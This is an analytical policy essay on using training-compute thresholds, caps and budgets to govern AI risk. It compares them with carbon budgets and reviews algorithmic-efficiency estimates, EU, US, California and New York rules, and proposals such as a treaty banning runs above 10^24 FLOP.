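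### Falling compute requirements

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, mainly because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Researchers usually call this *algorithmic progress*. To compare models from different years, they use *effective compute*, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become ten times as efficient, a 10^25 FLOP training run has the same effective compute as a 10^26 FLOP run with the old methods.

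Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on each run would keep that capability out of reach for a little over two years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Most newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues found a sixfold yearly fall, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family they used. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead researcher on that paper, gave a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates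 that the least compute needed to match a level other models have already reached halves every two months.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column assumes that each chip works as fast as the ones that trained Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | FLOP needed in three years | Time on 1,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 5.7 years |
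| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 weeks |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10 days |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 2 days |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 24 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, since it assumes three years in a row at the top of Ho's range. But a carbon budget would be unworkable if the warming caused by each tonne grew even threefold a year. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2029 would cause as much warming as a thousand tonnes emitted in 2026.

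A regulator could try to account for more efficient training methods by setting the limit in effective compute and lowering the FLOP figure each year. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that these updates would be enough if better pre-training methods were the only thing changing. But nobody knows how efficient a new method is until somebody has trained a model with it and tested the result, and by then the regulator is measuring capability.

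Efficiency also differs between companies at the same date. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute and scored 150 on the index, against Grok 4's 147. The gap probably comes from OpenAI's better methods rather than from a month of general progress, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. If so, a regulator would need a separate conversion factor for each company.

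### Whether better methods need bigger runs

Some research is more encouraging for compute limits. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and switched off individual improvements to see how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

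Much of the missing gain seems to come from developers' move in the late 2010s from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The benefit of this change grows with scale. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2017, the saving is about 77-fold. The Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

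If this is right, much algorithmic progress depends on building bigger models. A cap on compute would then also hold back the progress that would otherwise undermine it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is the training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With a T of 5 and an A of 10, capability is 25. Raising A to 100 doesn't change capability, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling T to 10 raises capability to 100.

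There are good reasons not to rely on this. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for gains that grow with scale and found that they were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues did find such gains, but their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated to 10^23, which Ho calls heroic. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The *Economics* paper suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were building large runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small ones.

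### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

The effect of a FLOP depends heavily on how a developer uses it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whether it comes from a car or a cement works.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went to *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers now add much more *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. Reasoning models learn to work through problems at length this way. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from, scored 48%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using that compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

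Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, since Ord took the slopes of performance against compute from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis. It adds that a better learning algorithm can more than double the slope for reinforcement learning. This makes regulation harder, because nobody outside the companies knows how much pretraining compute gives the same gain as a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, and the ratio keeps changing.

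Inference causes a deeper problem because it happens after training has finished, so the same weights could fall on either side of a limit depending on how much inference compute someone uses. Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing inference by one order of magnitude is equivalent to increasing pre-training by 0.7 orders of magnitude. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference, the four orders of magnitude are equivalent to 2.8 in pre-training. The model should then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26, which is more than Grok 4's training used.

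Ord admits that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point. The gains are also largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and few people could afford 10,000 times the usual cost for long. But someone planning a single serious attack might need that much inference for only a few tasks. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training-compute thresholds were shortsighted, partly for this reason, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which recommends that governments regulate inference as well.

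Counting inference FLOP wouldn't provide a fixed unit either. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share that December. Hardware is also changing. AI chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

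*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer get much of the benefit of a large training run without repeating it. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of the ability of the model it was distilled from, using about 3% of the training compute. Microsoft trained its small Phi-4 model partly on text written by GPT-4o. Phi-4 scores 131 on the capabilities index and GPT-4o scores 129, a difference within the margins of error.

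Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens compute limits on followers more than limits on leaders, because somebody has to build the large model first. A worldwide cap on the largest training runs would leave less to copy, but if only one country had a cap, its developers could still distill large foreign models.

Compute is still useful for picking out a handful of models to test, which is much easier than measuring how dangerous each one is. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it means much the same thing at every company. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the biggest spenders. GPT-5 was an exception, since it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 Astra went back to a very large run and led the index when Epoch scored it in September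 2026.

### Counting compute and stating the error

People also need to be able to measure the total, which is difficult because companies are secretive and it is unclear what to count. The standard method adds pre-training to later training and leaves out much of the rest. It usually ignores the compute that went into the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled, and into *reward models*, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. Generating artificial text for Phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. The EU's rules count compute used to generate such text, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Two companies could therefore do the same work and honestly report different totals.

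Climate scientists can check emissions against the carbon dioxide in the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of chips, since nobody can use more compute than the existing chips can provide. Five cloud companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the owners are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Chip counts are a good check on the compute in operation but a poor check on the size of any one training run, because they don't show what the chips are being used for.

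The last condition is that scientists can state the uncertainty. They can do this for compute and capability, but the uncertainty is very large and grows with time. The top of the likely range for the TCRE is 2.3 times the bottom, and that range will be much the same in three years. The top of Ho's range for algorithmic progress is 25 times the bottom after one year and more than 15,000 times the bottom after three. A government could use such numbers for a limit it planned to reset every few months, but not to divide up an allowance meant to last for decades.

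### From capability to danger

The capabilities index mostly reflects tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. Nor does a low score mean that it is safe, since Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score poorly despite being very capable in its own field. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute, but one weakness they list is that some dangerous narrow models need little of it. Developers test models for particular dangerous skills, but nobody has a formula for turning those results, or index points, into a probability of catastrophe.

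Even the shape of the relationship is unknown, and it matters a lot. If danger rose in step with the index, each tenfold increase in compute would add the same amount. But danger may rise faster than that. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with *time horizons*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon fitted well, explaining 85% of the variation. Combining that line with their line for compute gives:

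time horizon ∝ compute^0.62

With ten times the compute, AI could therefore finish tasks about four times as long, if methods stayed the same. If danger were proportional to the length of task AI can finish, its relationship to compute would be much closer to a straight line than test scores suggest. But there is no evidence that danger is proportional to task length, and a model that can do a week's work may be more or less than seven times as dangerous as one that can do a day's work.

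Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of measure also affects which developers we should expect to become dangerous. They compare a developer that spends more on compute each year with one whose spending stays the same, while both benefit from better chips and methods. The developer with constant spending eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100%, but the bigger spender can stay ahead forever on a measure without one.

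Both kinds of measure describe real dangers. Guiding a novice through making a known pathogen takes a fixed level of skill, which models trained with less compute will reach in time. A cap on the largest training runs would only delay that danger. The delay may be short, since Epoch AI finds that models with published weights are six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. Breaking into well-defended networks is different, because the defenders keep improving too. If the danger depends on staying ahead of them, the largest runs will remain the main concern, and a cap on those runs makes more sense.

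The size of a possible accident can also grow. Fogelson and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying how often a model misbehaves by how much harm each incident does. If misbehaviour became half as common each year while the harm from each incident tripled, expected harm would rise by 50% a year even as safety test results steadily improved.

### From danger to harm

This last link has the least data. Climate scientists can compare more than a century of emissions with more than a century of warming, but AI has produced no series of catastrophes that researchers could compare with compute to calibrate a budget.

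Evidence about smaller harms is only beginning to appear. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and again in September. They found no detectable increase in the share of people affected. This suggests that a jump in capability doesn't immediately harm ordinary people. But three months is a short time, and a poll of households would probably miss an attack on a bank or a power grid.

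A delay would not be surprising, because a more capable model may change little until people and organisations change how they work, which can take years. The harm it does also depends on how well they have prepared.

If institutions set the pace in this way, a given amount of compute can't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. The same model would do more damage in a country where hospitals run unpatched software than in one where they don't. Climate damage also depends on preparation, since a sea wall reduces the damage from a metre of sea-level rise. But a carbon budget still works because it limits warming, and a sea wall doesn't change the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. An AI budget that limited capability rather than harm would also work, provided that compute predicted capability.

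People who expect AI to automate its own research think the link between compute and risk could change very suddenly. They expect AI systems to build better AI systems, which will then do the research faster. Slow institutions elsewhere would hardly delay this, because it could all happen inside a few companies that already use AI for everything they can. Some people who hold this view expect a century of technological progress in a decade, which would leave governments and businesses little time to adapt.

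In the usual model of this process, progress accelerates if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, and fizzles out if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume efficiency has been rising only threefold a year. A higher rate would make acceleration more likely.

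There are early signs of the first step. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Their output seems to be growing more slowly. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

The pace of automated research may also be limited. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. Ho's main doubt is that if the best new methods only help in larger training runs, research can't go far without more chips. After weighing this, Ho considered a runaway acceleration less likely than before but didn't rule it out, and gave roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

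A gain of that size would make any limit in FLOP worthless almost immediately. A model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^21, or about three weeks on a single H100 chip. But if Ho's doubt is justified, scarce compute would prevent such a gain, and a cap on training runs could keep compute scarce. Governments might then have good reason to limit compute even though nobody can say how much danger each FLOP adds.

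## Compute thresholds in law

Governments have put FLOP figures into law before anyone has worked out how much danger a FLOP adds. They could do so because the figures are all trigger thresholds, which developers may cross if they accept extra duties.

### The European Union's 10^25

The EU's AI Act gives basic duties to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, such as publishing a summary of the training data. If a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses "systemic risk", and the company takes on heavier duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists these duties. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the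 model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of weights, the energy used in training, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

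These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

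The threshold has not changed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. It appears not to have announced one since.

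### From compute to classified tests in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained what *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Commerce Department could replace these thresholds without approval from Congress.

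President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI's Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26, came out the following month. No model released during the order's fifteen months is known to have crossed the threshold, although xAI would presumably have had to report Grok 3 while training it.

Trump's June 2026 order, EO 14409, identifies frontier models by what they can do. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) summary, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains that agencies must develop classified benchmarks of a model's hacking skills, and that the results determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The CRS summary mentions no compute figure. The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Under the order, the government asks companies to let it examine a covered model for 30 days before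 they release it to other trusted partners, such as power grid operators.

This comes closer to measuring danger than counting FLOP does, but it covers only one danger. The pass mark is secret, so a developer can't check it before spending $500 million on training. Companies may decline to take part, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills.

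### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

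California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

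New York's RAISE Act originally set a combined threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered cheaper models distilled from frontier ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting that law's $500 million revenue test. The 10^26 figure is in the statute itself. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

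### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The European Commission's published answers on the Act say the 10^25 threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". The Act likewise defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". A model can therefore count as a systemic risk because of how its capabilities compare with those of other models, even if no one has shown that it could do serious harm.

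EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Only four models had passed 10^25 by the end of that year, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The best known was GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's compute and more than any known model had used, so it was evidently meant for the next generation. Biden's order did not show how the figure was derived.

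Erben and colleagues, who advised the EU on the threshold, couldn't base a number on danger either. They see no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and write that the link between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". Biden's order at least allowed for the possibility that some models might be dangerous at a thousandth of the usual compute, by setting a lower threshold for biology. But legislators based none of the general thresholds on a measurement of danger. They chose round numbers close to the compute used for the largest models at the time.

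### How many models cross the line

A threshold set near the training compute of the largest models of 2023 was bound to fall well below that of the largest models of 2026. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold by projecting the world's total training compute and dividing it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table compares their central forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets, with the number of models Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025.

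| Models | Found by mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | – | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

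The forecast was close to the actual count in mid-2025, the last point at which it could be checked. Kumar and Manning predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, so steady growth would have meant 34 by mid-2025. Epoch AI found 33. This wasn't a hard test, because the count was already about 30 when Kumar and Manning published the forecast in April. Grok 3, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4 had passed 10^26 FLOP by that summer, which already reaches the bottom of the forecast range for the end of the year.

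No comparable public count exists for December 2026, because companies have mostly stopped disclosing enough information for outsiders to make one. Far fewer models have published estimates above 10^26 than the 24 Kumar and Manning expected, but this gap is better evidence of secrecy than of a wrong forecast. GPT-6 Astra's compute of nearly 10^27 is consistent with their range of zero to five models above that level.

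Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Erben and colleagues were much less certain, and their estimates of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be much help in deciding how many inspectors to hire.

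The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. That assumption seems more plausible than the model counts suggest, because just twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the Commission's 36 evaluators had to examine 77 models, each would have about two, but the models would still come from a fairly small number of companies.

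### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of these laws. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But a regulator must first decide which models to examine, and most of the better measures arrive too late for that decision. A model can't be tested until it exists, and its users can't be counted until it is released, but a developer can estimate compute while still planning the training run.

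Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that companies renting out chips can help to check it. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a university laboratory won't cross the threshold by accident, and a company that can afford to cross it can also afford the paperwork. They want regulators to use compute to choose which companies to examine more closely, and then use the results of that examination to decide what each company must do about any danger.

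Sara Hooker called fixed compute thresholds short-sighted. She questions whether compute tracks risk and expects any fixed number to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter has to do less than she assumes. Their point is fair, though limited. A threshold that flags some harmless models is still useful if each flagged model is then examined more closely.

But a filter also has to catch most of the models it is meant to catch, and here Hooker's objection is stronger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model, which has about 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb puts the training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. V3 became the basis for R1, one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025, and R1 would have stayed well under the threshold even with its extra training. The Commission could still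 designate such a model, but only after someone had noticed it.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone". Besides the problems of better algorithms and heavier inference, they note that compute doesn't measure how a model spreads through the economy. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute equally, even if one stays in a laboratory and the other screens job applicants for half the country's employers. Bommasani and colleagues still accept that compute may work best as an easy first filter, which is what Heim and Koessler recommend. Both groups would use compute to start an investigation but not to decide its outcome. They disagree mainly about how soon the filter will start missing too much.

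Measurement causes smaller problems. Erben and colleagues report that calculating training compute from the chips used can give a result that differs by up to a factor of two from calculating it from the model's size and data. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates of no more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could put any of them on the other side of the threshold. Combining models creates another problem. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten for simplicity, though they admit that this could let someone hide compute.

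### Which way to move the number

Almost everybody agrees that governments should revise the thresholds, but there are good reasons both to lower and to raise them. Better methods let a smaller training run reach the same capability, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models with that capability has to lower the threshold. But as more models exceed the threshold, a regulator with 36 evaluators has to raise it. Another reason to raise it is that models need less attention once hospitals and banks have learned to defend themselves against them.

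Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold of 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Training compute is growing four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months must allow for compute to roughly double.

A government could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning find that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make it much easier to plan staffing. With GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, the threshold today would be close to 10^26, about where Erben and colleagues want it. But developers couldn't be sure what the threshold would be when they finished training, and a leading company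 could shift it by choosing when to disclose a large run.

A rising threshold can also stop covering a fixed danger. Suppose that training a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that the compute required falls threefold each year. In two years, the same capability would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and rises fivefold each year would by then be 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 200 times too high to cover that training run.

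Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A rising threshold can still give early warning, because regulators will have examined the first model with that skill two years earlier and can alert laboratories and DNA suppliers before cheaper models catch up. It fails if the purpose is to supervise every dangerous model. A falling threshold would catch more of them but would soon cover hundreds of harmless models too. Erben and colleagues list the threshold's purpose among the questions the EU still has to settle. A small office can manage only early warning, so raising the EU's threshold seems right as long as the Commission uses its power to designate smaller models.

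### Adding tests and user numbers

The measures that Heim and Koessler consider too late for a first filter can still be useful later. A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must give notice before training, test results to decide which models need safeguards before release, and the number of users to find widely used models that the earlier checks missed. The EU already has the legal power to do most of this. Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes treating a model's number of users as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

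Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be certain enough that a run will cross the threshold only one to three weeks before the main training begins. At that point, it can report only the planned hardware, training time and basic design. They suggest a short notice then, with fuller reports when training ends and when the model is final. A regulator can therefore use compute to learn in advance that a very large model is coming, but not whether it will be dangerous.

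Using tests alone, as EO 14409 does, avoids relying on compute, which is weakly linked to danger. Tests would catch a small model with unusual hacking skills if someone submitted it. But a government can't run classified tests on every model, so it still needs a way to choose which ones to test, and under a voluntary scheme the companies do much of the choosing. The pass mark of a hacking test is also easier to dispute than a FLOP count, and Bommasani and colleagues ask which tests are trustworthy enough to carry legal weight.

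### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of the difficulty comes from attaching duties to a model, which is getting harder to define. Developers constantly update their models, build new ones from old ones and may use their best models internally for months before selling them. Someone has to decide whether each modified version counts as a new model. Applying the duties to the company mostly avoids that question. A company's security, testing habits and staff's freedom to report problems also affect all of its models, so it makes sense to inspect these practices once. Companies are also easier to keep track of because there are fewer of them. Epoch AI's 33 models came from twelve developers.

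The hard part is choosing which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures such as the number of employees. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may count as fairly small by some conventional measures. A threshold based on size alone would also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

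California combines a revenue test with a compute threshold, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model. A test based on spending on AI research would cover that laboratory, and seems a better choice than revenue for a law about dangerous capabilities. It would still miss a small team that built something dangerous cheaply, as would any threshold based on revenue or spending.

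### The price of a false alarm

Suppose twenty models a year cross a threshold and only one is dangerous. Under a trigger, the developers of the other nineteen have to test and report on harmless models. At $5 million per model, that would waste $95 million, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. Under a cap at the same level, nobody could build the nineteen, and the public would lose whatever medicines, software or scientific results they might have produced.

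The designers of a compute threshold that triggers review don't need to know where danger begins, but they need evidence that dangerous models are more common above the threshold than below it, and enough staff to review the models above it. Anyone proposing a cap needs at least a rough idea of where danger begins, and some reason to think that the harm prevented outweighs the loss of every harmless model above the cap. If the possible harm is large enough, a cap may be justified even when most of the models it forbids are harmless.

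However, Kumar and Manning point out that triggers might make companies less willing to release the models they cover. If a company kept its model out of Europe to avoid the paperwork, the trigger would work like a small cap for Europeans. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the duties light until tests find something worrying.

A trigger also helps produce the evidence that its designers lacked. Each model that crosses it adds a compute figure, test results and perhaps some incident reports, and after enough models a regulator can check whether the largest are the most dangerous. Under a cap, nobody could lawfully train the models needed to show that the cap was too low.

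## Caps and tradable allowances for compute

No country yet bans training a model because of its size, but several proposals would. Some would limit how fast the largest training run may grow from year to year, and others would set a maximum for each run. Only a few would set a budget, a fixed total that companies or countries would have to share, as with carbon.

### Growth of 58% a year

A 2023 proposal, modelled openly on the 2°C target, asked humanity to keep the largest training runs from growing by more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.2 of one is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58. The limit would therefore rise by 58% a year and a hundredfold every decade:

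maximum run in year Y = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

The target for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 80 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra nearly 160 times. Under the target, OpenAI couldn't have released GPT-4 until 2028 or 2029, depending on which estimate of its compute is right, and nobody could have used as much compute as Astra did before about 2037.

The line starts from 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2022, which had already passed when the proposal appeared. If the line had started on the day governments reached a deal, it would have rewarded anyone who delayed the talks, since the largest runs would have kept growing in the meantime. But a fixed line gets harder to accept every year. OpenAI, for example, would now have to make its next run more than a hundred times smaller than Astra's.

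The proposal gives no reason for the figure of 0.2, which came from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, and names no policy for achieving it. This was deliberate, so that people who disagree about why AI is dangerous could still support the same number. The 2°C target gathered support this way, but the governments that adopted it had good evidence that every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet. A company told to stay below 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP will ask what happens at 7 × 10^24, which the proposal doesn't explain. The students in Magdeburg also had an obvious number to agree on, but when they didn't know where the danger began, they gave about half of what they had proposed.

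The proposal also suggests counting in effective compute, which would make the target far stricter. If methods had improved threefold a year since 2022, each FLOP in 2026 would count as 81. The limit would then be about 8 × 10^22 actual FLOP, which 1,000 H100 chips could complete in a day and a half. Because methods would improve faster than the limit rose, the actual FLOP allowed would fall by almost half each year.

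### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a much lower limit that doesn't rise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, even those trained with far more compute.

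Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP by judgement rather than calculation. They write that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous AI and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they suggest a low one. They note that some fairly capable models were only slightly above it, including DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues also expect better methods to make a run of 10^24 FLOP more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect.

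This cap applies to each run separately, so a country could carry out any number of approved runs without using up an allowance. Enforcing it would still mean controlling nearly all AI chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. If 16 H100s worked as efficiently as the chips that trained Grok 4, they would take about two weeks to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and about three and a half years to complete one of 10^24 FLOP.

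The protection would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after three years 16 chips could achieve in seven weeks what now takes a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here, because a single discovery can outdo years of steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

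They acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. It would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It would also leave the chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement might build something dangerous quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay that by a decade or more, but people would then lose the AI they already use. The treaty also depends on dangerous AI needing large-scale training. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control inference too, which would need more intrusive inspections.

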